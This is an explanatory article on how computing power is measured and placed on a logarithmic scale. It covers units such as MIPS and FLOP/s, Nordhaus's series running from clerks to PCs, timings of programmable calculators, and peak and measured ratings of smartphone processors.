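# Comparing computing power, from pocket calculators to all the world's computers

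## How different machines are placed on one logarithmic scale

Computing power is the rate at which a machine, or a person with a pencil, carries out basic steps of calculation such as adding two numbers. Between 1850 and the early 2000s that rate grew roughly a trillionfold. Charts of computing power often place all of these on one axis: a pocket calculator, a smartphone, the Summit supercomputer (the world's fastest in 2018 and 2019, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee), a human brain, and all the world's computers together. Such a chart spans more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Every point on it depends on what someone chose to count. The brain's point is an estimate of the computing power a computer would need to do the same work, rather than a measurement.

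### Operations, instructions and FLOP

An operation is a single step of calculation. Adding 7 and 5 is one operation, and multiplying two sixteen-digit numbers can also be counted as one. A count of operations therefore means little without a definition of the step being counted.

For a processor, the natural step to count is the instruction, which is a program's order to do one elementary thing, such as add two numbers or copy a number between places in memory. The usual unit is the MIPS, a million instructions per second. In *The Progress of Computing*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2002) gives the example of a computer that executes 10 million instructions in 2 seconds and so runs at 5 MIPS. He explains that the unit is misleading because it counts a division the same as an addition, which takes much less work, and an instruction that handles 16-bit numbers the same as one that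 handles 64-bit numbers. He compares this to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute.

Some MIPS ratings measure a computer's speed relative to another machine rather than the number of instructions it runs per second. In the 1980s manufacturers rated computers against the VAX-11/780, a popular machine from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which the industry assumed ran at 1 MIPS. A computer that finished a test program five times faster was rated at 5 MIPS. Four years passed before Joel Emer of DEC measured the VAX-11/780 and found that it ran half a million instructions per second, according to the textbook supplement *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*. The machine kept its 1 MIPS rating, so later VAXes that ran 3 million instructions per second on some benchmarks were rated at 6 MIPS.

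Scientific computing needed another unit because it uses numbers of very different sizes. Computers store these in floating-point form, as digits and an exponent, so 602,000 becomes 6.02 and 5. A FLOP is one floating-point operation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes this as an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so a machine running at 10¹² FLOP/s performs 3.6×10¹⁵ FLOP in an hour. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both the count and the rate, which makes some published figures hard to interpret.

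### Precision, and peak against measured performance

Precision is the number of bits used to store each number. Sixty-four bits hold about sixteen significant decimal digits, thirty-two bits about seven, and sixteen bits about three. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data transfer to and from memory, so a chip built for them can process more of them each second. The US supercomputer El Capitan reaches 1.81×10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. On a benchmark that allows shorter numbers for part of the work, the same hardware reaches 1.67×10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 9.2 times as many. TOP500, which has ranked supercomputers since 1993, reports both figures in *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

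Peak performance is the rate a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. Anyone can calculate it from a specification sheet. A chip that completes two floating-point operations at each tick of a 50 MHz clock has a peak of 100 million FLOP/s, the figure Intel gave when it announced its i860 chip in 1989. Measured performance is the rate on a stated program, and it can rank machines differently. *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS* reports that when i860 systems became available for testing in 1991, with 40 MHz parts, a rival computer built around the R3000 chip ran the standard benchmarks about 15% faster, although its peak was only about 16 million FLOP/s.

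For supercomputers the standard program is LINPACK, which solves a large, dense system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. LineShine, a Chinese machine, took first place on it in June 2026 and still held it in November, as TOP500 (2026) reported. The June announcement gives four ratings for the one machine:

| Rating of LineShine | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Theoretical peak, 64-bit | 2.74×10¹⁸ |
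| LINPACK, 64-bit | 2.20×10¹⁸ |
| Mixed-precision version of LINPACK | 7.92×10¹⁸ |
| HPCG, a benchmark limited mostly by the movement of data | 2.20×10¹⁶ |

The highest is 360 times the lowest, and nothing about the machine changes from one row to the next.

### Installed and effective capacity

The combined computing power of many computers can be given as installed capacity or effective capacity. Installed capacity is what they could do if they all ran all the time, calculated by multiplying the number of devices by the rating of each. Effective capacity counts only the time they are in use. Ten million laptops at 10¹⁰ instructions per second each have an installed capacity of 10¹⁷ instructions per second. If their owners use 1% of it, the effective capacity is 10¹⁵.

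Naik (2014), in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate that home computers use between 0.1% and 1% of their capacity. This is a quick estimate, not a survey, but it implies that a world total could drop by two or three orders of magnitude if it counted only the capacity in use instead of all installed capacity. *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* (López and Hilbert, 2012) reports effective capacity for communication but installed capacity for computation, because of the data available.

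### Reading a logarithmic axis

On a linear scale, all but the largest entries would look the same as zero. If the axis were 24 cm long with 3×10²² operations per second at the top, Summit, at 2×10¹⁷, would be 0.0016 mm above zero. A machine at 10¹² operations per second would be less than the width of an atom above zero.

A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten the same length. If that length is 1 cm, a 24 cm axis runs from 1 to 10²⁴. Summit is at 17.3 cm and the top entry is at 22.5 cm, and the 5.2 cm between them represents a ratio of 150,000. A factor of two takes up 3 mm anywhere on the axis, since the base-ten logarithm of 2 is 0.30.

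Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios. The point midway between 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ is therefore 10¹⁵, which is a hundred-thousandth of the upper figure. The axis also has no zero, so a bar's length depends on where the designer started the axis, and a dot is a safer mark.

A logarithmic scale also makes errors look small. On a scale 24 cm long, a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten is only 1 cm out of place. That error is harmless when comparing a calculator with a supercomputer, but it matters a great deal when two points are only a centimetre or two apart. LineShine's four ratings alone would cover 2.6 cm.

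### Building the chart

Whoever draws the chart first chooses a unit, such as FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, then looks for a figure for each machine and converts any that are in a different unit. The last step, which people tend to skip, is to mark the uncertainty from both the original measurement and any conversion.

Some conversions lose no accuracy. Changing the prefix turns 143.5 petaflop/s into 1.435×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Dividing 1 by the time per operation gives a rate, so a person who takes 80 seconds to do a multiplication performs 0.0125 multiplications per second, but that rate may not hold for addition. A peak calculated from the clock speed and the number of arithmetic units is also valid if the chart presents it as an upper limit.

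Treating one instruction as one FLOP is a convention. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* uses it when describing a world total in instructions per second as "similar to FLOPS". The convention can overstate or understate a machine's floating-point performance. A processor without floating-point circuits may need tens or hundreds of instructions for one FLOP. On a recent processor, one vector instruction can multiply sixteen pairs of 32-bit numbers and add the products to sixteen others, which makes 32 FLOP. A chart that uses the convention should probably show an uncertainty of at least one order of magnitude in each direction.

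Other conversions use a ratio observed in a few machines. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* relates FLOP/s to TEPS, or traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a system moves information through a network. Eight supercomputers had a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for each trillion FLOP/s. Applying this ratio to a brain assumes that brains have the same balance between communication and arithmetic as those supercomputers.

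### A list with mixed units

Wikipedia's list of computer performance by orders of magnitude does not convert its figures to a common unit. Its opening line gives instructions per second as the unit and FLOPS as the basis for ordering, but many entries fit neither description.

| Entry | Listed figure, per second | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Person multiplying two 10-digit numbers on paper | 0.002 | One multiplication in 500 seconds |
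| Zuse Z3, 1941 | 0.3 and 1.2 | Multiplications, then additions |
| Flicker too fast for the eye to see | 50 | A limit of perception, with no arithmetic in it |
| Intel 4004, 1971 | 9.2×10⁴ | Instructions |
| Intel i486, 1989 | 1×10⁶ | FLOP on LINPACK |
| Intel i386, 1985 | 1.1×10⁷ | Apparently instructions; no source |
| GeForce GTX 480 graphics card, 2010 | 1.3×10¹² | FLOP at peak |
| IBM Roadrunner supercomputer | 1.03×10¹⁵ | FLOP on LINPACK, 64-bit |
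| GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card, 2022 | 1.32×10¹⁵ | Low-precision operations for AI |
| Summit, 2018 | 1.4×10¹⁷ | FLOP on LINPACK, 64-bit |
| Summit, analysing genomes | 1.9×10¹⁸ | Operations in a mixture of precisions |

The figure for the i386 is eleven times that for the i486, the faster chip that replaced it, because the i386's figure appears to be an instruction rate and the i486's is a LINPACK score. A graphics card for home computers ranks above Roadrunner, the first machine to pass 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on LINPACK. Summit appears twice, with figures that differ by a factor of 13.

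This list rates ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1945, at 18 operations per second, while Wikipedia's separate list of the fastest computers gives it 5,000, nearly 280 times as many. Both figures are defensible. The larger is its rate for simple additions, and the smaller comes from a dataset that tries to rate whole machines on a common scale. Higher up, the list also includes estimates for the human brain and for computers that nobody has built, in the same format as the test results.

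Using the same benchmark for every machine makes the results comparable. Our World in Data's *Computational capacity of the fastest supercomputers* uses the best LINPACK result of each year from 1993 to 2025, so any two points on its chart can be compared. But LINPACK tests only one type of computation, as Our World in Data warns, and the series cannot include an adding machine or a clerk.

### Nordhaus's series, from pencil and paper to the personal computer

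*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 devices, from clerks doing arithmetic by hand to the machines of 2006. No single test suits all of them, so the paper uses several and links the results into one series.

His unit is a person. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has a computing power of 1. To combine the two speeds he used a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec, which assumes seven additions for every multiplication:

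computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The second bracket is the average time per operation, which for the clerk is (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8, or 16.1 seconds. The first bracket stands for the information each operation delivers, and it rises with the length of the numbers ("words") and the size of the memory, both in bits. A five-digit number takes about 16.6 bits, and Nordhaus gives the clerk a memory of 3.3 bits, which is one decimal digit. The first bracket then comes to 16.0 and the whole expression to 1.

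The mix of seven to one is an assumption about what people compute, and it suits bookkeeping better than modern software. Nordhaus therefore used different measures for different periods. He rated machines from before about 1944 by their addition times. For computers from then until around 1975, he used an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, who had weighted each kind of operation by its frequency in real scientific and commercial programs. He rated later machines by benchmark suites, chiefly those of the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which include tasks such as playing chess and simulating a crash. Machines rated on two measures can be used to convert one to the other. If a computer scores 100 on the old test and 20 on the new one, multiplying every new score by five continues the old series.

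These are the medians that Nordhaus found for each period, with the height each would have on an axis of 1 cm per factor of ten:

| Period | Computing power (clerk = 1) | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 0.8 cm |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 1.3 cm |
| 1940–1949 | 1,700 | 3.2 cm |
| 1950–1959 | 1.2×10⁵ | 5.1 cm |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9×10⁶ | 6.5 cm |
| 1970–1979 | 7.5×10⁷ | 7.9 cm |
| 1980–1989 | 1.5×10⁸ | 8.2 cm |
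| 1990–1999 | 4.0×10¹⁰ | 10.6 cm |
| 2000–2006 | 8.4×10¹¹ | 11.9 cm |

Generations of mechanical calculators take up little more than the first centimetre of the scale. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, give or take a few years.

The figures for early machines are the least reliable. Many old machines could not multiply, so Nordhaus assumed that their operators multiplied by repeated addition. He assumed a memory of one word for machines that worked by counting upwards. Estimates for the same early machine differed by as much as a factor of three, and he considers all figures from before 1945 subject to large errors. Performance also depended on the operator. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion with an abacus added fifty numbers in 75 seconds on average, against 120 seconds for the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. The champion's performance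 makes the abacus about four and a half times as powerful as manual arithmetic. Judging by Japanese licensing examinations, a user at the lowest grade gained only about 10% over manual arithmetic.

Chaining different measures together could also let errors accumulate. To check, Nordhaus timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer performing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, and put the times into Moravec's formula. The result was 4.7×10¹¹ times manual speed, compared with 4.1×10¹¹ for the same machine in the chained series. The two figures are within 15% of each other, which is close for a series spanning eleven orders of magnitude, but the test covers only addition and multiplication, the two tasks on which a clerk and a computer are easiest to compare.

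Nordhaus's revisions suggest a wider margin of error. In the 2002 version of the study, manual arithmetic is rated at 0.08 units and the VAX-11/780 at a million, so the VAX is 12.5 million times as fast as the clerk. In the 2007 article it is about 150 million times as fast. The clerk is also faster in the 2007 article, taking 7 seconds for an addition instead of 10, which by itself would have narrowed the gap. The twelvefold increase must therefore come from changes to the formula and the links. It is reasonable to allow for an error of an order of magnitude in any statement that a computer equals a certain number of people with pencils.

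To include supercomputers in his series, Nordhaus converted FLOP/s to his own units using what he calls a "rough conversion ratio" of 475 units per FLOP/s. A nominal VAX instruction per second is about 150 units on his scale, so one FLOP equals roughly three instructions. Treating the two as equal therefore introduces an error of only about a factor of three, at least for machines of that type.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the work from 2007 to 2022. They linked three generations of SPEC benchmarks using machines that had scores on more than one, and found an improvement of about two orders of magnitude since 2000. Their sample leans towards high-end servers. They also had to decide what "faster" means, because SPEC publishes both the time a machine takes to complete one task and the number of tasks it completes in a given time. The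 two measures diverged after 2005, when clock speeds stalled and manufacturers put more cores (separate processing units) on each chip. A sixteen-core chip can complete nearly sixteen times as many tasks as a single core in the same time, but may be no faster at completing one task.

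## Pocket calculators

### Pen and paper

A person with pen and paper is slower than any calculator, taking about 500 seconds to multiply two ten-digit numbers, or 0.002 multiplications a second. The usual source for this figure is *The Neumann Compendium*, a 1995 volume of papers by the mathematician John von Neumann. The same volume gives 10 seconds for the same multiplication on an electromechanical desk calculator of the 1940s.

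Other figures for hand calculation allow a rough check. In long multiplication, you multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two ten-digit numbers need 100 single-digit products and two five-digit numbers need 25. Dividing the total time by the number of products lets us compare tasks of different sizes.

Nordhaus took his figures for manual arithmetic, such as 80 seconds to multiply two five-digit numbers, from a monograph by the adding-machine maker Burroughs, Moravec's estimates and his own tests. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss made a much older estimate. According to Futility Closet's *The Best of Times* (2005), the mental calculator Zacharias Dase once multiplied two 100-digit numbers in his head in 8 hours 45 minutes, and Gauss thought a skilled mathematician with pencil and paper would need at least half that time.

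| Origin of the figure | Digits in each number | Time | Seconds per digit product | Implied ten-digit multiplications per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann volume | 10 | 500 s | 5.0 | 0.002 |
| Nordhaus | 5 | 80 s | 3.2 | 0.003 |
| Gauss | 100 | 15,750 s | 1.6 | 0.006 |

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) illustrates the size of its world total with a comparison that implies a fourth figure. The world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4×10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007, and a person working by hand would need about 2,200 times the age of the universe to match one second of their work. The universe is about 4.3×10¹⁷ seconds old, so the person completes 0.007 calculations a second, or one every two and a half minutes. The comparison is probably loose, because the paper's master of the abacus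 is 44 times as fast as this person, whereas Nordhaus's champion was only four and a half times as fast as manual arithmetic.

The figures for long multiplication therefore agree to within a factor of four. The choice of operation makes a larger difference. Nordhaus's clerk performs 0.14 five-digit additions a second, 70 times the rate for ten-digit multiplication.

### The Calculator Performance Index

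A programmable calculator can run without anyone pressing keys, so a stopwatch is enough to measure its speed. The *Calculator Performance Index* is an online table of such timings, mostly for Hewlett-Packard (HP), Casio, Sharp and Texas Instruments models from 1974 onwards. Every machine runs a version of the same short program:

1. Store the number 10 as a counter.
2. Take the counter's value, add 1, subtract 0.0004567, add 70, subtract 69, multiply by 7 and divide by 11.
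3. Subtract 1 from the counter. If it has not reached zero, go back to step 2.
4. Take the logarithm of the last result, then the sine, then the square root twice.

A calculator set to degrees and base-ten logarithms should finish with 0.264577. Fast machines run the whole program 10, 100 or 1,000 times, because a fraction of a second is too short to time by hand.

The index is P = 34/T, where T is the time in seconds for one run. The 34 was meant to be the number of arithmetic operations in the program, but the author acknowledged in a December 2010 correction that it was too low. Each trip through steps 2 and 3 takes five additions and subtractions, one multiplication and one division. Ten trips make 70 operations, and the four functions at the end bring the total to 74. Including the instructions for storing numbers, recalling them and jumping back to step 2 brings the count to roughly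 100. The published index still uses 34, so multiplying it by about 2.2 gives arithmetic operations per second, and multiplying it by about 3 gives instructions per second.

These instructions are the steps of the user's program, such as "add" or "recall". Each one does much more than a single internal instruction of the calculator's processor.

The HP-65 of 1974, HP's first programmable pocket calculator, took 16.5 seconds, so its index is 34 ÷ 16.5, or 2.1. By the corrected counts, it performed 74 ÷ 16.5 = 4.5 arithmetic operations and 100 ÷ 16.5 = 6.1 program instructions a second. Nordhaus's clerk would need nearly six minutes for the fifty additions and subtractions alone.

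The HP Prime, which the table dates to 2014, completed 1,000 runs in 2.73 seconds. That is 74,000 arithmetic operations, or about 27,000 a second, which is 6,000 times the rate of the HP-65 forty years earlier.

| Calculator | Year | Runs | Time | Arithmetic operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP-65 | 1974 | 1 | 16.5 s | 4.5 |
| TI-59 | 1977 | 1 | 13.4 s | 5.5 |
| Elektronika MK-61 | 1983 | 1 | 89 s | 0.8 |
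| HP-32S | 1988 | 10 | 10.2 s | 73 |
| HP-48GX | 1993 | 10 | 2.26 s | 330 |
| HP 50g | 2006 | 10 | 1.31 s | 560 |
| HP-35s | 2007 | 10 | 35.9 s | 21 |
| HP Prime | 2014 | 1,000 | 2.73 s | 27,000 |

A calculator's release year is a poor guide to its speed. The HP-35s came out nineteen years after the HP-32S but is three and a half times slower. The HP Prime is far faster than everything else in the table that runs on a calculator's own hardware; the HP 50g reaches about a fiftieth of its speed.

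Small details of the program also affect a calculator's measured speed. On the HP-48GII, writing the constants with a trailing decimal point ("70." instead of "70") made the program nearly five times faster, cutting the time for ten runs from 7.3 seconds to 1.54. This is probably because the calculator treats a number without a point as an exact integer, which takes more work to handle.

### Where the time goes

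The 74 operations differ greatly in speed, which their average does not show. In *WP-34S*, Samek (2013) timed operations separately on the WP-34S, a scientific calculator made by loading new software onto HP's 30b business calculator. He ran a 30-second loop containing one copy of an operation, then two, then three. The extra time for each added copy is the time the operation itself takes, excluding the loop.

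| Operation on the WP-34S | Per second, whole numbers | Per second, random decimals |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4,218 | 2,729 |
| Subtraction | 4,421 | 3,402 |
| Multiplication | 4,115 | 2,134 |
| Division | 3,688 | 979 |

The machine computed 221 square roots, 47 sines or 21 natural logarithms per second. Its fastest operation was about 200 times as fast as its slowest.

Samek's timings also show which operations take the most time in the *Calculator Performance Index* test. The WP-34S needs 0.136 seconds for one run of the test program. The times for all 74 operations, using the slower rates for decimals, add up to about 0.11 seconds, and storing and branching can account for the rest. The two square roots, the sine and the logarithm together take 0.078 seconds, more than half of the run. Without these four operations, the test would rate the calculator at well over a thousand operations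 a second.

Decimal arithmetic is one reason even simple operations are slow. A computer normally holds numbers in binary, where 0.1 has no exact form, just as one third has none in decimal. Calculators usually avoid the resulting rounding errors by storing each decimal digit separately in four bits. The processor then has to work through a number digit by digit, as a person does on paper. Paul Dale, a developer of the WP-34S, explained in reply to Samek that its arithmetic routines keep track of how many digits a number has and skip the trailing zeros, which is why whole numbers go faster than random decimals.

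Intel designed the 4004 processor of 1971 for a calculator. It handled four bits at a time and ran up to 92,000 instructions per second. Adding one pair of digits might take ten instructions to fetch both digits, add them with any carry, correct the result to a decimal digit, store it, move to the next pair and check whether any remain. Adding two ten-digit numbers would then take 100 instructions, so the chip could do about 900 such additions a second. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by repeated addition takes an average of four and a half additions for each digit of the multiplier, or 45 in all. That would be 4,500 instructions, so the chip could do about 20 multiplications a second. Some calculator chips were simpler still and passed numbers along one bit at a time.

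Interpretation also takes a large share of the time. A calculator decodes each step of the user's program as it runs and then calls the routine for that step, instead of translating the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. On the WP-34S, rearranging the stored numbers took 0.13 milliseconds, more than half the 0.24 milliseconds for a whole-number addition, although it involves no arithmetic. Samek suspected that moving the numbers took the time. Dale thought it more likely that the interpreter did, since copying a few numbers in memory is quick.

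Results for desktop computers in the *Calculator Performance Index* show roughly how much interpretation can slow a program. An Intel processor running at 3.5 GHz, with the test compiled into machine code, performed 620 million arithmetic operations a second, or one for every six ticks of its clock. A similar processor at 3.4 GHz, running the test in the interpreted language Python, performed 16 million, or one for every 215 ticks. The chips are similar enough that most of the fortyfold difference comes from the software. Hardware still matters a great deal. A program that imitates the HP-42S on an iPhone 4 runs the test about 4,000 times as fast as the HP-42S itself.

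### The speed of the user's fingers

Most people think of a pocket calculator as something simpler than an HP-65. A four-function model adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, but it cannot store a program, so someone has to press the keys for every operation.

In the 1946 Tokyo contest, the US Army operator took 120 seconds to add fifty numbers of three to six digits, which gives a rough idea of how quickly a person can press the keys. If the numbers averaged four and a half digits and each needed one more key press to add it, he pressed about 275 keys, or 2.3 a second. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on a pocket calculator takes 22 key presses, or just under 10 seconds at that speed. A chip like the 4004 would need a twentieth of a second for the multiplication and would be idle the rest of the time.

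The result is about 0.1 ten-digit multiplications a second, 50 times the rate for pen and paper and the same as for the electromechanical desk machine. The gain is smaller for adding columns of short numbers. Nordhaus recounts a 1909 comparison by Burroughs in which a clerk took nine minutes to add by hand and a minute and a half to do the same work with one of the company's machines. This was the manufacturer's own comparison, but a sixfold gain is plausible for a task that consists mostly of entering digits.

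A faster chip would have done little for these users, and manufacturers had no reason to pay for one. *A Craving for Calculation*, a history of the calculator industry, describes how manufacturers used improvements in four-function chips entirely to lower prices. The 4004 first appeared in 1971, in a desktop calculator made by the Japanese company Busicom. Busicom's pocket model of the same year used a custom chip with just over two thousand transistors that could only run a calculator. Custom chips remained cheaper because pocket calculators sold in such large numbers, reaching seven million worldwide in 1973.

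Chip speed matters more when a single key press starts a long calculation. In a mailing-list post, Olwen (2020) compared several calculators on a test calculation and found that the Casio fx-991EX, a non-programmable school model, was faster than the HP 50g, a programmable professional model. This result is a reason not to assume that such school calculators are as slow as four-function models, even though they cannot run the *Calculator Performance Index* program.

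### The rate used in world totals

To estimate the world's computing power, Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information*, treat pocket calculators as a type of general-purpose computer and estimate their installed capacity in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion*, explains that the rate for each device reflects only its hardware, not improvements in software algorithms.

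Hilbert and López estimated that calculators made up 0.03% of the world's installed general-purpose computing capacity in 2007. The total was 6.4×10¹⁸ instructions per second, so the calculators' share was 1.9×10¹⁵. That would be 1.9 million instructions per second for each calculator if there were a billion of them, a number chosen only for illustration, or about 290,000 if there were one for each of the 6.6 billion people then alive. Hilbert and López therefore assumed a rate of at least a few hundred thousand instructions per second per calculator, unless the world had more calculators than people.

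The HP 50g and the HP-35s, both on sale by 2007, performed 560 and 21 arithmetic operations a second in the timed test. The lower hardware rate, 290,000 a second, is about 500 times the HP 50g's result and 14,000 times that of the HP-35s. Assuming there are a billion calculators raises the ratios to 3,400 and 92,000. The hardware rate is therefore roughly three to five orders of magnitude higher than the rate at which a user's program does arithmetic.

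Both rates can be right, because a calculator executes hundreds or thousands of machine instructions for each decimal operation. But treating one instruction as one FLOP introduces an error of about a factor of three on a VAX, and of at least several hundred on these calculators. This matters most for estimates of the 1980s, when calculators made up a large share of the world's general-purpose computing.

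When Hilbert and López estimated effective capacity for 2007, the calculators' share rounded to zero.

### Placing a calculator on the axis

Programmable calculators do floating-point arithmetic, although in decimal and usually with fewer digits than a 64-bit number holds. The timed arithmetic rate is therefore the one to set beside a supercomputer's FLOP/s. These are the heights on an axis with 1 cm for each factor of ten, starting from one operation per second:

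| Entry | What the figure counts | Rate per second | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with pen and paper | Ten-digit multiplications | 0.002 to 0.007 | −2.7 to −2.2 cm |
| Four-function calculator, keyed by hand | Ten-digit multiplications | 0.1 | −1.0 cm |
| HP-65, 1974 | Arithmetic in the timed test | 4.5 | 0.7 cm |
| HP 50g, 2006 | Arithmetic in the timed test | 560 | 2.8 cm |
| HP Prime, 2014 | Arithmetic in the timed test | 27,000 | 4.4 cm |
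| Average calculator, 2007, from Hilbert and López | Machine instructions | 2.9×10⁵ to 1.9×10⁶ | 5.5 to 6.3 cm |

A programmable pocket calculator of unspecified model could perform anywhere from about 1 arithmetic operation a second (Elektronika MK-61) to about 30,000 (HP Prime). That range is too wide to be much use, but specifying a model and year narrows it considerably. Every calculator that the *Calculator Performance Index* dates to between 1974 and 1980 performs between 2 and 6 operations a second, so a chart showing a 1970s calculator can put it at about 5 FLOP/s and label it "HP-65, 1974".

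## Smartphones

A smartphone does its arithmetic on three kinds of processor, usually on a single chip. The central processor (CPU) has a few fast cores and runs the operating system and most apps. The graphics processor (GPU) has hundreds of simple arithmetic units that do the same operation at the same time, which suits drawing a screen, where every pixel needs the same calculation. The neural processor mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, the main operation in AI models, and uses low precision to do this quickly. Each processor has its own speed rating, and a phone's highest rating can be hundreds of times its lowest.

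### Ratings for an expensive phone and a cheaper one

The iPhone 18 Pro, on sale since September 2026 from $1,199, uses Apple's A20 Pro chip. Its GPU has a peak of 2.9×10¹² FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Apple publishes no such figure for the CPU, but the 4.93 GHz clock speed of its two fast cores allows an estimate. In earlier Apple designs, each fast core has four vector units, and each unit can multiply and add four pairs of 32-bit numbers per clock cycle. If that is still true, the two cores have a combined peak of 3.2×10¹¹ FLOP/s, or half that in 64-bit arithmetic. This estimate leaves out the four slower cores and the neural accelerators that TechSpot reports Apple has added to all six cores.

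Apple (2026) advertises "double the AI processing power" of the previous chip for its neural processor, the Neural Engine, but gives no number. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) puts each of the previous three generations at about 35 trillion operations per second, so the new one should reach about 70 trillion.

These are probably 8-bit operations. *What the ANE is*, a technical guide to the Neural Engine, describes it as 16-bit hardware. The computer reseller Hoxton Macs reports that a developer measured 19 trillion FLOP/s on the M4, a related chip for Macs and iPads that Apple rates at 38 trillion operations per second. Chipmakers conventionally rate 8-bit arithmetic at twice the 16-bit speed, which would explain the difference. The iPhone 18 Pro's Neural Engine may reach only about 35 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

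A mid-priced Android phone from 2021 gives a rough idea of what a cheap phone can do in 2026. Longbottom's *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets* measures the speed of the 2021 phone's CPU but not of its other processors.

| Phone and processor | Precision | Type of figure | Operations per second | Height at 1 cm per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
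| iPhone 18 Pro, Neural Engine | Probably 8-bit | Inferred rating | 7×10¹³ | 13.8 cm |
| iPhone 18 Pro, GPU | 32-bit | Peak | 2.9×10¹² | 12.5 cm |
| iPhone 18 Pro, two fast CPU cores | 32-bit | Estimated peak | 3.2×10¹¹ | 11.5 cm |
| iPhone 18 Pro, two fast CPU cores | 64-bit | Estimated peak | 1.6×10¹¹ | 11.2 cm |
| 2021 Android phone, eight CPU cores | 32-bit | Measured | 3.6×10¹⁰ | 10.6 cm |
| 2021 Android phone, one CPU core | 64-bit | Measured, LINPACK | 2.0×10⁹ | 9.3 cm |

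Only the 64-bit rows use the same precision as a supercomputer's LINPACK score. Apple's programming language for its GPUs doesn't support 64-bit floating-point numbers, so the GPU's much higher figure has no direct 64-bit equivalent.

### Calculating a peak rating

The peak rating of a GPU comes from three numbers:

peak = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock rate

The A19 chip in the iPhone 17 has five GPU cores with 128 arithmetic units each, or 640 in all. Each unit can multiply two numbers and add a third in one cycle, which counts as two operations. Specification tables list the clock at 1.62 GHz, so the peak is 640 × 2 × 1.62×10⁹, or 2.07×10¹² FLOP/s.

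Zakharko (2025), in *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*, tested this chip with long chains of multiplications and additions and measured 1.88×10¹² FLOP/s, or 91% of the peak. Assuming that every unit was busy, he calculated a clock rate of 1.46 GHz from this result. The gap may therefore exist because the GPU runs at a lower clock rate than the tables indicate.

The A19's GPU also has separate circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. Zakharko's results for the same GPU depend heavily on the type of arithmetic:

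| Arithmetic on the iPhone 17's GPU | Measured operations per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit | 1.88×10¹² |
| Ordinary, 16-bit | 3.2×10¹² |
| Grids of numbers, 16-bit | 7.5×10¹² |
| Grids of numbers, 8-bit | 1.35×10¹³ |

The formula also shows that phone ratings grew more from adding GPU units than from raising clock rates. The first iPhone's GPU, in 2007, had 8 units at up to 103 MHz, for a peak of 1.6×10⁹ FLOP/s. The iPhone 15 Pro's GPU, in 2023, had 768 units at about 1.4 GHz, for a peak of 2.15×10¹² FLOP/s. That is a 1,300-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling about every 19 months. The number of units grew 96-fold and the clock rate about 14-fold.

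Since then, 32-bit performance has grown much more slowly. The iPhone 18 Pro's GPU has a peak only 35% higher than that of the iPhone 15 Pro, released three years earlier. Apple has put more of its effort into low-precision hardware for AI, which a chart of 32-bit ratings doesn't include.

### Heat, battery and memory

A phone can run near its peak only briefly. Most phones have no fan, so they lower the chip's clock rate when it gets too hot. Better cooling can make a phone faster over a long session without changing its peak rating. The iPhone 17 Pro gained a vapor chamber, a flat sealed container in which a liquid evaporates near the chip and condenses elsewhere, spreading the heat. Notebookcheck found clearly better sustained performance as a result. Apple says a larger chamber in the iPhone 18 Pro contributes to a further gain of up to 40%. MacRumors (2026) warns that early benchmark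 results for that phone, which come from short runs, do not predict its speed in prolonged gaming. Zakharko ran his tests outdoors on a cold evening to keep the phone cool, though he suspected this had little effect.

The battery sets another limit. Apple advertises up to 36 hours of video playback for the iPhone 18 Pro. If the battery holds 16 watt-hours, a typical amount for a large phone, the phone draws less than half a watt during playback. A program that made the phone draw 8 watts would empty the battery in two hours.

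Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the processor, can limit even a cool phone on a charger. Zakharko calculated how much data the A19's grid-multiplying circuits would need if every number came from main memory:

1. A 32 × 32 grid of 16-bit numbers takes up 2 kilobytes, so a pair of grids takes up 4.
2. Each GPU core has four sections, and each section can multiply a pair of grids in 256 cycles. It needs 16 bytes per cycle, so the core needs 64.
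3. At 1.46 billion cycles per second, that is 93 gigabytes per second for one core, or 467 for all five.

The A19's memory supplies 68 gigabytes per second, about a seventh of that. His test avoided the problem by repeatedly reusing numbers stored in a small, fast memory inside the GPU. Other programs also reuse data where they can, but some have little to reuse.

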